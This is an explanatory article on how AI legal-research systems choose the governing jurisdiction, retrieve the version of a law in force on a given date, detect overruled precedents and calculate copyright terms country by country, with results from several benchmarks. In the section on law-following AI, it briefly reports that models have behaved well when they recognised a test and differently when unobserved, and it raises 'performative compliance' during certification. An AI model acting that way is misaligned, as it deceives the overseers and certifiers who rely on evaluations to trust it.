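Neither ruling is final. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 because reasonable lawyers could differ on what "infringing copy" means. It refused Stability permission to appeal on trademarks. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The Swiss law firm MME (2026) reports that OpenAI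 appealed the other ruling in early December 2025, and Bristows still listed that case as under appeal after the Suno ruling. An AI system that answers "Do AI models contain copies of what they learned from?" should therefore say which country and which model a ruling concerned, and check whether the ruling still stands.

### Blocking visitors by country

A publisher that is allowed to show a work in some countries but not others can try to block visitors from the others. The EU's highest court considered whether such blocking is enough in a case about Anne Frank's manuscripts. Parts of them are in copyright in the Netherlands until 2037 but in the public domain in Belgium and many other countries. In 2021 the Anne Frank Foundation in Amsterdam and other Dutch organisations put a free scholarly edition online and blocked access from countries where the manuscripts were still in copyright.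 The Anne Frank Fund, which owns the copyright, sued, arguing that people in the Netherlands could get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a visitor appear to be somewhere else.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 9 July 2026 that state-of-the-art geo-blocking counts as effective even though a VPN can defeat it (*Copyright in the European Union and geo-blocking*, 2026). If the blocking is too weak to count as effective, the publisher is responsible, not the VPN provider. The ruling answers a question from the Dutch Supreme Court, which still has to decide the dispute.

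The Canadian user's agent could apply the same idea by making the full book available only to American buyers. The ruling does not bind British or American courts, and it concerned a free website, but it supports treating each country separately. If the court had required a block that nobody could bypass, publishers might have had to keep the manuscripts offline everywhere until the Dutch copyright expired.

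### Four policies for a global system

A developer with users in a hundred countries needs a general policy on whose law its system follows. The most obvious policy is to work out which law governs each act, usually local law, and follow it. This comes closest to what a court would do, and it gives people the rights and duties that apply where they live and act. But the system has to get the place, the choice-of-law rule and the local law right, and models have made many mistakes about local law even when they had the correct place.

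Following the developer's law is much simpler. The company's lawyers know it, the company has to obey it anyway, and every user gets the same treatment. But a model that followed only American law might help a user in Germany copy something that American fair use allows but German law forbids. It could also refuse things that are lawful where the user lives. People outside the United States have no vote on American law, so there is little reason for it to control what they can do at home.

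A cautious developer may prefer to follow the strictest law anywhere because, in principle, an act that satisfies it is lawful everywhere, so the system never has to determine where anyone is. This works well when the stricter rule is easy to follow. For example, a tenant who sends a signed letter instead of an email follows the stricter of two rules and pays only for a stamp.

As a general policy, however, following the strictest law applies one country's bans to everyone else. Thailand punishes insults to its king with up to fifteen years in prison. A system that followed Thai law everywhere would refuse to help a Swedish student write a satire about the Thai monarchy, which is lawful in Sweden. Any government could then restrict what people worldwide can do with the system by passing a law at home. Applied to copyright, the policy would keep Anne Frank's manuscripts from Belgian readers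 because of a Dutch copyright. It also fails when laws conflict directly. If one country requires a company to delete a record and another requires the company to keep it, neither law is stricter.

The remaining policy is to vary the system's behaviour by region, based on where the user appears to be. This keeps a country's bans within that country, and outsiders can check it by comparing versions. It works well when the audience's location decides the matter, as in publishing, but badly for the skier in Munich, whose question falls under Austrian law. It can also make censorship more efficient, because a government can demand a different version for its own citizens without drawing complaints from users elsewhere.

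A sensible system would combine these policies. Local law is the right default for answering questions, since the user wants to know the law that applies. For publishing and selling, regional blocking lets an agent respect one country's law without imposing it on another. When an act involves several countries, following the strictest of their laws makes sense if the user loses little by it. If the Canadian user does not care about the picture on page 40, the agent can leave it out of both editions.

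### Law-following AI and unjust laws

Kolt and colleagues propose that designers use established conflict-of-laws principles to determine the jurisdiction. A system could draw on the user's current location, what it knows about the user or the company deploying it, and any agreement that names a governing law. It would look up each jurisdiction's rules in a regularly updated database and take the rules for choosing between jurisdictions from its instructions. Kolt and colleagues also call for tests of whether systems choose correctly. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should have the authority to choose. Users and companies already have some authority to choose the law that governs a contract, but in the EU, at least, they cannot choose the law that governs copyright infringement.

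Cullen O'Keefe, who contributed to that paper, had made a more far-reaching proposal with other colleagues in 2025, called "law-following AI". *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes and criticises it. O'Keefe and colleagues want advanced agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. They warn that the market may otherwise reward "AI henchmen", which obey their owners even when that means breaking the law. They also want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person. An agent would need certification before being deployed for high-risk uses, especially in government.

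They argue for using law as the standard mainly because it is more legitimate: laws come out of a public political process, while a company's staff are not representative of society. They also consider law more objective than "human values", which people disagree about.

Hernandez Delgado thinks the legal side of the proposal is workable. Under Spanish law, for example, people can already sue investment funds that are not legal persons, and regulators can fine those funds. But she doubts that relying on law avoids disagreements about values. Laws can lag behind society or reflect the biases of dominant groups, and different countries' laws can conflict. She notes that O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge such problems. An agent that follows only the letter of the law may find a harmful action that the wording allows. To follow the spirit of the law, it has to judge what the law is for, which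 requires the moral reasoning that the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary.

Her other objection is that nobody knows how to make an agent follow the law reliably. In experiments, models have behaved well when they recognised a test and differently when they thought nobody was watching. An agent might therefore obey the law only during certification, which she calls "performative compliance". She recommends a benchmark that can detect this, along with continued monitoring after deployment. This objection applies equally to any other standard an agent is trained to follow, so it is not a reason to prefer values to law, though it does weaken the claim that law is the easier target.

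Unjust laws are a harder problem for the proposal. A government may order companies to identify gay users or delete reports of a massacre. The argument from legitimacy gives no reason to obey a dictatorship's order, because no accountable political process produced it. Kolt and colleagues refer to rules "developed through legitimate institutions and processes", which would exclude many such laws. But somebody has to decide which institutions are legitimate, and democracies pass unjust laws too. The strict rule-following that Posner observed would be a weakness here, because a model that ignores sympathy may apply a cruel law as readily as a fair one.

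Courts can refuse to apply an unjust foreign law, but only if it clearly violates the basic principles of their own legal system. This is called the public policy exception. In 1975, several judges in Britain's highest court said that English courts should not recognise a Nazi decree that had stripped Jewish emigrants of their citizenship and property. An AI system has no legal system of its own to supply those principles, so its developer would have to write them down, which would require the kind of value judgement that following the law was meant to avoid.

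A developer can narrow the problem by distinguishing between what a law forbids and what it requires. If a country bans a book, a system can decline to supply it there and tell the user why, but it does not have to report the user for asking.

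## Finding the version of the law that was in force

Once a system knows whose law governs, it has to find the text that applied on the relevant date. This takes five steps:

1. Work out the relevant date from the facts.
2. Identify the provision that answers the question.
3. Retrieve only the versions of that provision that were valid on that date.
4. Check for transitional provisions and later court rulings.
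5. Apply the resulting text to the facts.

The German blood-sample case shows how each step works. The question was whether, on 3 March 2017, a police officer could lawfully order a sample from a suspected drunk driver without asking the judge on duty.

The date is easy to find here because the question contains only one. A real case file would also give the dates of the laboratory report, the charge and the trial, and a program that looks for anything resembling a date could pick the wrong one. A user might also write "last spring" or give no date at all. Models usually get the arithmetic right. In Li and colleagues' tests on Chinese cases, GPT-5.4 counted the days between two events correctly 98% of the time. It was correct only 59% to 69% of the time when deciding whether a legal right had expired, which also requires knowing the rule on time limits.

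The provision is section 81a of the Code of Criminal Procedure. But if the officer had suspected only a regulatory offence, such as driving after using cannabis, the exception that now lets police act without a judge would be in section 46 of the Act on Regulatory Offences, and a system that retrieved only section 81a would miss it.

In March 2017, section 81a required an order from a judge unless the delay would endanger the evidence. An act dated 17 August 2017 removed this requirement for certain traffic offences from 24 August. Retrieval can fail because the database lacks the old text or the search ranks the new text higher. It can also fail because someone recorded the date of the act as the date the change took effect, which puts a week of cases under the wrong version.

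The act had no transitional provision for section 81a, so the old version governs, and under it the order was unlawful. A model given the right text can still wrongly conclude that the order was lawful, for example by assuming that the matter is always urgent because alcohol breaks down in the blood.

### One blood sample, two versions

Suppose the driver's trial takes place in November 2017, after the change. Which version applies then depends on what the court has to decide.

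| Question | Version that applies |
|---|---|
| Was the order lawful when the officer gave it? | Old |
| Can the court use the blood result as evidence? | New |
| Can a court punish the officer for bodily harm? | New |

An appeal court in Rostock decided the question about evidence on 3 November 2017. In December 2016, police had taken blood from a driver without a judge's order, while she kept pulling her arm away because she was afraid of needles. The court held that the new rule applied to all pending cases, so the result could be used whether or not the police had broken the old rule. It did not decide whether they had.

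Putzke and Putzke, in *Geltung des Rückwirkungsverbots bei Verfahrensverstößen*, agree with the ruling. Germany's constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were not crimes at the time, but drunk driving was already a crime and the amendment did not change that. Changes in procedure apply to pending cases at once unless the legislature provides otherwise. Putzke and Putzke acknowledge a serious objection, that the state should have legal authority before it forces a needle into someone's arm. Other German courts have nevertheless agreed with the Rostock court, and Verkehrsrecht aktuell's *Wegfall des Richtervorbehalts* (2019) reports the same result for decisions to withdraw a driving licence.

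The question about the officer reached Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG). In April 2017 the officer had not tried to reach a judge or prosecutor before ordering a blood sample from a driver who admitted smoking a joint two days earlier. The authorities dropped the case against the driver because of this breach, and the driver wanted the officer prosecuted. BVerfG's *2 BvR 2630/18* (2019) explains that the officer went free because, when criminal law changes between an act and the decision on it, German courts apply the version that is mildest for the accused. The driver objected that the state could escape claims for damages by changing the law afterwards. The court replied that such claims follow their own rules.

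A filter set to 3 March 2017 would therefore find the right text for the first question and the wrong text for the other two. A safer system would retrieve the version valid on the day of the act and also show the model any later versions, with their dates and transitional provisions. But this also carries a risk, because models tend to choose the newer law when they have to decide between versions.

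Huang and colleagues tested a simple remedy for that tendency on Chinese cases: a short reminder to consider when the events took place and whether the newer law applied retroactively, with no rule for deciding. On cases under the old law, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from about 14% to about 50%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 24% to 42% at high reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose only from about 2% to about 11%. A longer reminder that explained the rule and its exceptions usually added little. More reasoning effort without a reminder rarely helped.

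These scores are stricter than they look, because they count the provisions that the model and the court both cited in the same version, as a share of all those that either cited. However, the gains are for cases under the old law, and a reminder that simply pushed models towards old law would produce them too. An operator who adds a reminder should also test it on cases under the new law.

### What date-filtered retrieval adds

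Prior and colleagues' experiment shows how much the third step matters. Its 312 questions on German law fall into three classes. In 115, the answer depends on an amendment made after the models' training cutoff, as with the tenant's email. Another 113 depend on an older version of a single provision, as in the blood-sample case. The other 84 involve several provisions, at least one in an older version, as in the negligent auditor's case.

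An AI model wrote the questions from successive versions of six statutes. Two senior law students and a lawyer checked 697 of the questions and rejected more than half, often because the amendment changed only the wording or because both versions led to the same result.

The researchers tested five models. ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered the questions on recent amendments, and ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 answered the other two classes of questions. All three developers have since released newer models, so the results are more useful for comparing methods than for judging today's models.

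Each model answered from memory, with web search, and with two kinds of date-filtered retrieval. Both kinds of retrieval first extract the date from the question and discard every version of the law that was not valid then, while the model names the relevant statute. One kind, similarity search, then finds the passages closest in meaning to the question and supplies the full provisions they come from. In the other, the model reads the statute's table of contents and chooses which provisions to open.

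The table gives the percentage of questions with a fully correct outcome.

| Questions and model | Memory | Web search | Date filter, similarity search | Date filter, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent amendment, ChatGPT-5.1 | 40 | 47 | 83 | 83 |
| Recent amendment, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 | 63 | 87 | 83 |
| One older provision, ChatGPT-5.2 | 50 | 47 | 73 | 73 |
| One older provision, Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 | 64 | 79 | 81 |
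| One older provision, DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 | 40 | 50 | 44 |
| Several provisions, ChatGPT-5.2 | 43 | 39 | 57 | 62 |
| Several provisions, Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 | 64 | 74 | 79 |
| Several provisions, DeepSeek V3.2 | 27 | 30 | 39 | 45 |

Date-filtered retrieval beat both memory and web search in every row. On recent amendments, the two kinds of retrieval did not differ significantly, which suggests that the date filter matters more than the search method. Removing the filter on a subset of the questions substantially reduced accuracy.

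DeepSeek V3.2 never scored above 50%, even when the filter gave it text from the right period. With similarity search, ChatGPT-5.2 declined to answer 20 of the 84 questions that each involved several provisions, and each refusal counted as a failure. A refusal is safer than a wrong answer, but it may mean that the search missed some of the provisions the question needed.

These percentages overstate the models' ability, because random guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right. Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 got 40% right but never gave fully correct reasoning, and it applied the right version of the law on only 14% of those questions. For example, it could correctly tell the tenant that the email is valid, but only because it gives the landlord fair warning, which would be no use as an argument in a dispute.

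A model that confidently applies an outdated rule would probably also score below 50% on such questions. The researchers chose amendments that change the answer, so the old rule often gives the wrong one.

Date-filtered retrieval also improved the reasoning. On recent amendments, 46% to 51% of answers had fully correct reasoning, compared with 3% for ChatGPT-5.1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with web search. Even in the best setting, about half of the answers had some flaw in the argument. Another AI model graded the answers, and a legal expert who scored 192 of them mostly agreed with its grades, but less often on whether an answer cited the right provisions.

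### Why similar texts need a date filter

An ordinary search system has trouble telling versions apart because it ranks texts by similarity of meaning, and successive versions of a provision are often nearly identical. For example, Article 219 of the French tax code set the standard rate of corporate income tax at 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. A question about "the corporate tax rate in 2019" matches all of these versions about equally well.

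Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, avoid the problem by searching for the article first and then using the date to choose the version. They asked eleven models 209 questions about figures in French tax law, such as thresholds and allowances. From memory, the models gave the right article and figure for 3.0% of questions on average. The result was 2.7% when the researchers gave them the right article in its current version, and 98.3% with the two-stage search.

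The contrast is so large partly because the researchers kept only questions that every model had failed from memory, and the current text contained the answer to only one of them. A system that holds only current law was therefore bound to fail almost all of them. The 98.3% is the more informative result, although 84% of the questions named the article, which made it easier to find. The answers were also single figures, while the German questions required a legal argument. That difference probably explains much of the gap between 98% here and at most 87% there.

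Cymbler and colleagues also describe three errors that their questions do not test. A system may return a version that parliament has enacted but that is not yet in force. It may misread a request for the text "before the 2019 reform" and return a different old version. Or, when a user asks what a reform changed, it may retrieve only one of the two versions it needs to compare, which would happen if its filter allowed only one date.

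### Why web search favours recent text

Web search gives a model access to new law but is much less reliable for old law. Prior and colleagues split their questions about older versions of the law into two groups, divided at 30 October 2014. With web search, models scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher on the more recent group, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average difference across all settings was only about 0.05.

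They attribute this to search tools that favour recent content. Someone looking for a statute usually wants the current version, so ranking it first makes sense. The models that sort search results may add to the effect. Prior and colleagues cite an experiment by Fang and colleagues in which language models ranked passages higher when they carried newer, invented publication dates, even though the content was unchanged.

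Old texts are also harder to find. Germany has no public, authoritative, machine-readable database of past versions, so Prior and colleagues used a privately run website. A web search for section 81a as it stood in March 2017 will probably find the current text and articles about the 2017 reform, which may not quote the old wording.

An agent can improve its chances by putting the date in its search query, but models do not do this reliably without training. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) compares search agents built on the same model with the same instructions. Those without special training made between 97 and 227 queries that mentioned a time, while the agent trained on dated legal questions made more than 500. A date in the query only influences how results are ranked, so the agent still has to check that the page it opens gives the text for that date.

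### How much the wrong version costs

The German and French researchers chose questions whose answers depend on the version of the law, so their results do not show how often the version matters in ordinary cases. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) comes closer to showing this by using court decisions from Thailand.

A study of 156,650 decisions by four Thai courts compared the text of each cited section on the day of the decision with its text on 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, at least one cited section had since been amended or repealed. The share was 67% for the Supreme Court, whose decisions go back to 1935, and 23% for a specialised appeal court whose decisions begin in 2016. Half of the decisions from the 2010s cited a section that changed within five years.

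A decision counts if even one of its citations has changed, and many amendments do not affect the relevant rule, so it does not follow that half of the cases would end differently today.

To measure the effect on answers, the researchers turned 1,670 decisions into test cases and gave them to 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model received the sections the court had relied on, once in the version in force on the day of the decision and once in the current version. Three AI judges graded the verdict and the reasoning from 0 to 10 on the Thai Bar Council's scale, and the researchers used the middle grade.

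In a 2014 case, a woman had died without a husband, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court refused the claim because the law did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model given the current text wrongly awarded the sister the money, but it decided the case correctly when given the old text.

In a second experiment, the models searched for the law themselves, either in a collection of current law or in one filtered by the date of the decision. The table shows how many points out of 10 the models lost on average with current law.

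| Cited law since the decision | Cases | Loss when given the current text | Loss when searching current law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 487 | 0.01 | None |
| Amended | 759 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 | 0.47 |

The cases where the law did not change are the control, because both versions of the prompt contain the same legal text and any difference in score is noise. That difference is close to zero, so the lower scores for amended and repealed laws must come from the change in the law. Repeal lowers scores more than amendment does because the current law often has no text left for the model to use.

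The losses are smaller in the search experiment because models often fail to find the right section in either collection. The search found the court's sections 40% of the time in the current-law collection and 48% in the dated one. Models that rarely used the search tool gained almost nothing from better dates. A system builder should therefore keep repealed provisions in the collection and let the search software apply the date filter, as Akarajaradwong and colleagues recommend. The builder should also check that the model uses the search tool.

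#### Changes of wording and changes of rule

The loss on amended law averaged 0.25 across 759 cases. In 331 of them, the amendment changed only the wording, and reading the current text caused no loss. In the other 428, the amendment changed the rule that decided the question, and the loss averaged 0.45.

The length of an amendment is a poor guide to whether it changes the rule. Thailand's rule on dividing property after a divorce used to refer to "the man and the woman" and now refers to "each spouse", but a couple arguing over two plots of land would get the same answer under either wording. An amendment to the Bankruptcy Act replaced "the two preceding sections" with section 115 alone, and this small edit removed some buyers' protection against losing what they had bought from a bankrupt seller. Larger edits tended to do more harm, but only when they changed the rule.

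A system that monitors statutes for changes could use this distinction to decide which amendments need a lawyer's attention. It would have to compare what the old and new texts require, because counting changed words would miss the bankruptcy amendment.

The wrong version is also easy to overlook in an answer. In cases where the rule had changed, the models cited almost the same sections whichever text they read, since an amended section usually keeps its number. The verdict often stayed the same too, and the models agreed with the court in 57.6% of answers with the current text and 59.2% with the old one. Most of the loss came from weaker reasoning, so anyone who checks only the section number or the verdict will miss much of it. This may be why the problem has had little attention. None of the 53 legal benchmarks that the researchers reviewed grades whether an answer uses the right version.

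#### Why stronger models lose more

Muse Glimmer 30B, the best of the 13 models, lost 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law, while OpenThaiGPT 8B, one of the weakest, lost 0.09 and 0.48. Akarajaradwong and colleagues attribute this to stronger models basing their answers more closely on the text they receive. Weaker models use the text less, so a wrong text does less harm. Molfetta and colleagues' finding that larger models were more likely to follow altered legal texts is consistent with this explanation.

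A simpler explanation is that OpenThaiGPT 8B scored only about 2 out of 10 with the correct text, so its score could not fall far. Both explanations may be true.

The researchers expect the penalty to grow as models improve. This is plausible for models that rely on the text they are given, but the strongest models also have much more legal knowledge. Without the relevant sections, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 on a subset of the cases, higher than any of the 13 models scored with them. Such a model might detect that a text is too recent for the case. The version-swap experiment included no such model, so the question is still open.

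The losses are small compared with the benefit of having any legal text at all, which added 0.8 to 2.4 points. The experiment also skips the first step of the procedure, because it always uses the date of the decision. Using that date is easy to automate, but a court deciding a dispute over an old contract may apply the law from the time of the contract. In such cases, even the "correct" text in the experiment could be too new.

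### When a court has overruled an earlier decision

In countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, much of the law comes from court decisions, called precedents, that later courts have to follow. A precedent has no validity dates. It stops being good law when a court overrules it, but the text of the old decision stays the same. A system could read all of *Roe v. Wade* and find no sign that the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022.

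Lawyers check whether a case is still good law with a citator, a database that lists later decisions citing the case and marks how they treated it, for example whether they followed, limited or overruled it. Shepard's and KeyCite are the best-known American citators. An AI system without access to one would have to find the later decisions itself and read each to see whether it overruled the case.

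Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested that second task. They used 236 instances in which a majority of the US Supreme Court had explicitly overruled an earlier decision. The models received the full text of the later opinion, which was typically about 17,600 words long, and had to do three things:

- name the case or cases that the opinion overruled;
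- confirm that it had overruled a particular case, where the correct answer was always "true";
- judge the reverse claim, that the earlier case had overruled the later one, where the correct answer was always "false".

| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the true claim | Rejected the reverse claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
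| Qwen3 235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |

Some models named only one of several overruled cases. For example, the Supreme Court overruled two earlier decisions in *Payne v. Tennessee*, but one answer gave only one. Other models picked a case that the overruling opinion only mentioned, or one that did not appear in it at all. One model answered that a 1914 decision had overruled a 1925 case.

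A model can reject the reverse claim from the years alone, because an earlier court cannot overrule a later one, so the high scores on this task show less than they seem to. A model that rejected every claim would score 100% here and 0% on the previous task, and Qwen3's scores were close to that.

The two best models failed differently on the true claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times, while GPT-5 did so only three times but wrongly answered "false" 55 times. For a legal AI system, "unknown" is the better failure because it can prompt a search or a check by a person. A wrong "false" would leave the user relying on a precedent that no longer holds.

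GPT-5 named the overruled cases correctly for 82% of the opinions since 1954 but only 35% of those before 1882. The older group had just 17 opinions, so the 35% figure is rough. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models have seen too little nineteenth-century legal language. Newer models have replaced all five models tested and may well read long opinions better.

The test was also easier than real research because it supplied the overruling opinion. Someone who asks about a precedent usually doesn't know whether such an opinion exists. A citator solves that problem, but its labels need careful reading, because a court may overrule a decision on one point and leave the rest standing, or undermine it without using the word "overrule". The test left out cases where the overruling was implicit.

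An amended statute usually leaves earlier events under the old text, but American courts normally apply a new Supreme Court ruling to cases that are still open, even if the events happened before the ruling. A system that filtered court decisions by the date of the event, as it should filter most statutes, would retrieve the overruled precedent and miss the decision that replaced it. It should instead search case law up to the present and then check whether the new ruling applies retroactively to the user's case.

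## Working out copyright and trademark status country by country

Copyright is one of the few areas of law where a system can calculate many of the answers, usually from the year a work was published or the year its author died. It has to do this separately under the law of each country where the user will copy or sell the work. For trademarks, it has to check the register instead.

### Three formulas

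Three rules cover most of the world, according to The Public Domain Review's *What Will Enter the Public Domain in 2027?*

| Length of copyright | Work is free from 1 January of | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 95 years from publication | Year of publication + 96 | United States, for older published works |
| Author's life plus 70 years | Year of death + 71 | United Kingdom, Australia, Russia, most of the EU and South America |
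| Author's life plus 50 years | Year of death + 51 | Most of Africa and Asia, including China |

The formulas add an extra year because copyright runs to the end of the calendar year, whatever the month of publication or death. William Faulkner's novel *As I Lay Dying* was published in the United States in 1930. Its 95-year term ended on 31 December 2025, and *Lifecycle of Copyright* (Tucker, 2025) lists it among the works free of copyright there since 1 January 2026.

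The statutes confirm these rules. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Duration of Copyright* reproduces the American provisions, including the one that extends every term to the end of the calendar year. The United Kingdom's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* sets a term of 70 years from the end of the year in which the author dies. WIPO's *Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works*, the main international copyright treaty, sets a general minimum of the author's life plus 50 years. A system that concludes a novel entered the public domain 30 years after its author's death has probably made a mistake.

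Even official guidance goes out of date. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Extension of Copyright Terms*, a circular last revised in January 2025, puts works published before 1 January 1930 in the public domain. That cut-off was right in 2025, but in December 2026 it is 1 January 1931, and it will move again on 1 January 2027. A system that copied the circular's date would treat every book from 1930 as still under copyright. The circular also gives the 95-year rule, so the system should use that to calculate the cut-off from the current date.

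### Exceptions to the formulas

For American works published from 1931 to 1963, the system should first check whether the owner renewed the copyright. The first term lasted 28 years, and the copyright ended then unless the owner renewed it. Some books from the 1950s have therefore been in the public domain for decades, while others will be under copyright until the 2050s. The date on the title page isn't enough to tell them apart, so the system has to search the renewal records.

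In the United States, copyright in a work created since 1978 lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. If an employee wrote the work as part of the job, copyright lasts 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first.

Sound recordings have their own copyright terms. In the United States, recordings first published between 1923 and 1946 are protected for 100 years, according to the law firm AGG's *Get Your Fix With Public Domain Day 2026*. George Gershwin's song "I Got Rhythm" dates from 1930 and has been in the public domain there since January 2026, but a recording released in 1930 stays under copyright until 2031. The recordings that entered the public domain in 2026 were from 1925, according to Jenkins and Boyle's *Public Domain Day 2026*.

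For a work by several authors, the 70 or 50 years usually start when the last of them dies. For films, British law counts from the last death among the principal director, the writers of the screenplay and dialogue, and the composer of music written for the film. British law also protects the typographical layout of a published edition for 25 years. Someone who scans a British edition of Dickens published in 2010 is copying a layout that is under copyright until the end of 2035, although Dickens died in 1870.

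Some countries extend copyright for particular authors. France adds thirty years for those who died in its service. Antoine de Saint-Exupéry, who wrote *The Little Prince*, disappeared on a wartime flight in 1944. His book has been in the public domain in most of the EU since 2015 but remains under copyright in France into the 2030s.

### The rule of the shorter term

A country can protect a foreign work by copyright for less time than its own works. Under the rule of the shorter term, in Article 7(8) of the Berne Convention (text published by IPPT), the term cannot exceed the term in the work's country of origin unless the law of the country where the owner claims protection provides otherwise. The country of origin is usually where the work was first published.

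Faulkner died in 1962, so a term of life plus 70 years would keep *As I Lay Dying* under copyright in the United Kingdom until 2033. But when a work's country of origin is not the United Kingdom and its author was not British, British law protects it only as long as the country of origin does. The American copyright ended in 2025, so the British one did too. *Directive 2006/116/EC* (2006) sets a similar limit in the EU for works from outside it. Germany is an exception because an 1892 treaty with the United States gives American works the full German term, so a German publisher has to wait until 2033. Canada's term was life plus 50 years when Faulkner's copyright ran out there, so Canadians have been free to print the novel since 2013.

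The United States does not apply the rule of the shorter term, under which a foreign work loses protection once its copyright expires in its country of origin. George Orwell died in 1950, and *Nineteen Eighty-Four* has been out of copyright in Britain since 2021. The novel was published in 1949 and stays under American copyright until 2045.

The country of origin can be hard to determine. If a book comes out in two countries within 30 days, the law treats the publications as simultaneous. Under British law, the country of origin is then the United Kingdom if it is one of the two, while under the Berne Convention it is the country with the shorter term. If Faulkner's novel had reached London bookshops three weeks after it reached New York's, it would still be under copyright in Britain.

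### When a legislature extends copyright

Legislatures have often extended copyright terms. An extension usually applies only to works still under copyright when it takes effect.

Canada extended its copyright term from life plus 50 years to life plus 70 on 30 December 2022. According to the Canadian Association of Research Libraries (CARL, 2023), works whose author died in 1971 or earlier remain in the public domain, and the new term applies if the author died in 1972 or later. Lester Pearson, a former prime minister, died on 27 December 1972. His writings would have entered the public domain on 1 January 2023, but the extension took effect two days earlier, so they will remain under copyright until 2043. No other works under the general rule will enter the Canadian public domain before then.

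An extension can also revive expired rights. Virginia Woolf died in 1941, and her British copyright ended fifty years later. When the United Kingdom implemented an EU directive lengthening copyright terms, her books came back under copyright from 1996 to the end of 2011. A publisher who printed *Mrs Dalloway* in London in 1994 owed the former copyright owner nothing. One who started printing it in 1998 still did not need the owner's consent, but had to give notice and pay a reasonable royalty. Also in 1996, the United States restored certain foreign copyrights that had lapsed because their owners had not met American formalities. A missing renewal is therefore weaker evidence that a book is out of copyright if the book is foreign than if it is American.

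### Winnie-the-Pooh in three countries

A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*, died in 1956, and E. H. Shepard, who drew the pictures, died in 1976. The text and the pictures have separate copyrights. The table gives the year in which each enters the public domain, always on 1 January, for the first book and its 1928 sequel, *The House at Pooh Corner*.

| Part | United States | Canada | United Kingdom |
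|---|---|---|---|
| Text of *Winnie-the-Pooh* (1926) | 2022 | 2007 | 2027 |
| Drawings in *Winnie-the-Pooh* | 2022 | 2047 | 2047 |
| Text of *The House at Pooh Corner* (1928) | 2024 | 2007 | 2027 |
| Drawings in *The House at Pooh Corner* | 2024 | 2047 | 2047 |

The Intellectual Property Office's *A bear of very little copyright* (2025) confirms the British dates for the first book and the American date for its text. If a British publisher asks in December 2026 whether it can print Milne's text, the right answer is "not yet", but in four weeks it will be "yes".

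A system is most likely to get Canada wrong. A model that applies the old "life plus 50" rule to the drawings would calculate 1976 + 51 = 2027 and treat them as out of copyright twenty years too early. A model that applies only the current "life plus 70" rule to the text would calculate 1956 + 71 = 2027 and report that it is still under copyright, although it has been free in Canada since 2007. Because both wrong calculations happen to give 2027, they could seem to confirm each other.

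To get both parts right, a system needs the old rule, the new rule and the provision that stops the extension from reviving expired rights. That provision is in the budget act that made the change, so a system that retrieves only the current section on copyright terms will miss it.

Retrieval can also return an outdated rule. *Winnie the Pooh in the public domain* (2022), a page by Copibec, a Canadian organisation that manages copyright licences, gives Canada's term as 50 years, which was correct when the page appeared. The page also describes the book as free in Canada since 2007 without treating the drawings separately. It links the 95-year American term to the transfer of rights to Disney, although renewed US copyrights from that period last 95 years regardless of who owns them.

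The official text is safer, but its dates can be misread. The Government of Canada's *Copyright Act* (2002) page dates the old version of section 6 from 31 December 2002 to 29 December 2022, and its *Copyright Act* (2022) page dates the current version from 30 December 2022 to 19 October 2026. The first end date is when the old version stopped applying, but the second shows only how recently the website was updated. A program that read the second as an expiry date would treat Canada as having no general copyright term after 19 October 2026.

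CARL considers it unclear whether Canada generally applies the rule of the shorter term, which could affect the Canadian date for the drawings. The date is probably the same either way, because the drawings' country of origin is presumably the United Kingdom, where they also stay under copyright until 2047.

Copyright in China still lasts for the author's life plus 50 years, so adding 50 years to the year of Shepard's death gives the right answer there, though not in Canada. His drawings should enter the public domain in China on 1 January 2027.

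### The layers of a character

Characters change as new books and films appear, and each new work's copyright covers only what it adds. An American appeals court applied this principle to Sherlock Holmes in 2014. It rejected the argument by Arthur Conan Doyle's estate that the detective stayed under copyright until the last stories entered the public domain. Writers could use Holmes as he appeared in the stories already out of copyright, provided they left out what the later ones had added.

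In the United States, anyone has been able to write new stories about Pooh since 2022, but they could not include Tigger, who first appears in *The House at Pooh Corner*, until 2024.

Stephens's *Winnie the Pooh's Copyright (and Other) Wars* traces Pooh's red shirt, which people usually associate with Disney, to a board game from Stephen Slesinger, an American producer who bought merchandising rights from Milne in 1930. Disney acquired those rights only in 1961. The date the shirt enters the public domain therefore depends on when the game came out and whether anyone renewed its copyright. A court might also consider a plain red shirt too small an addition to protect. An illustrator can avoid the question by leaving the shirt off.

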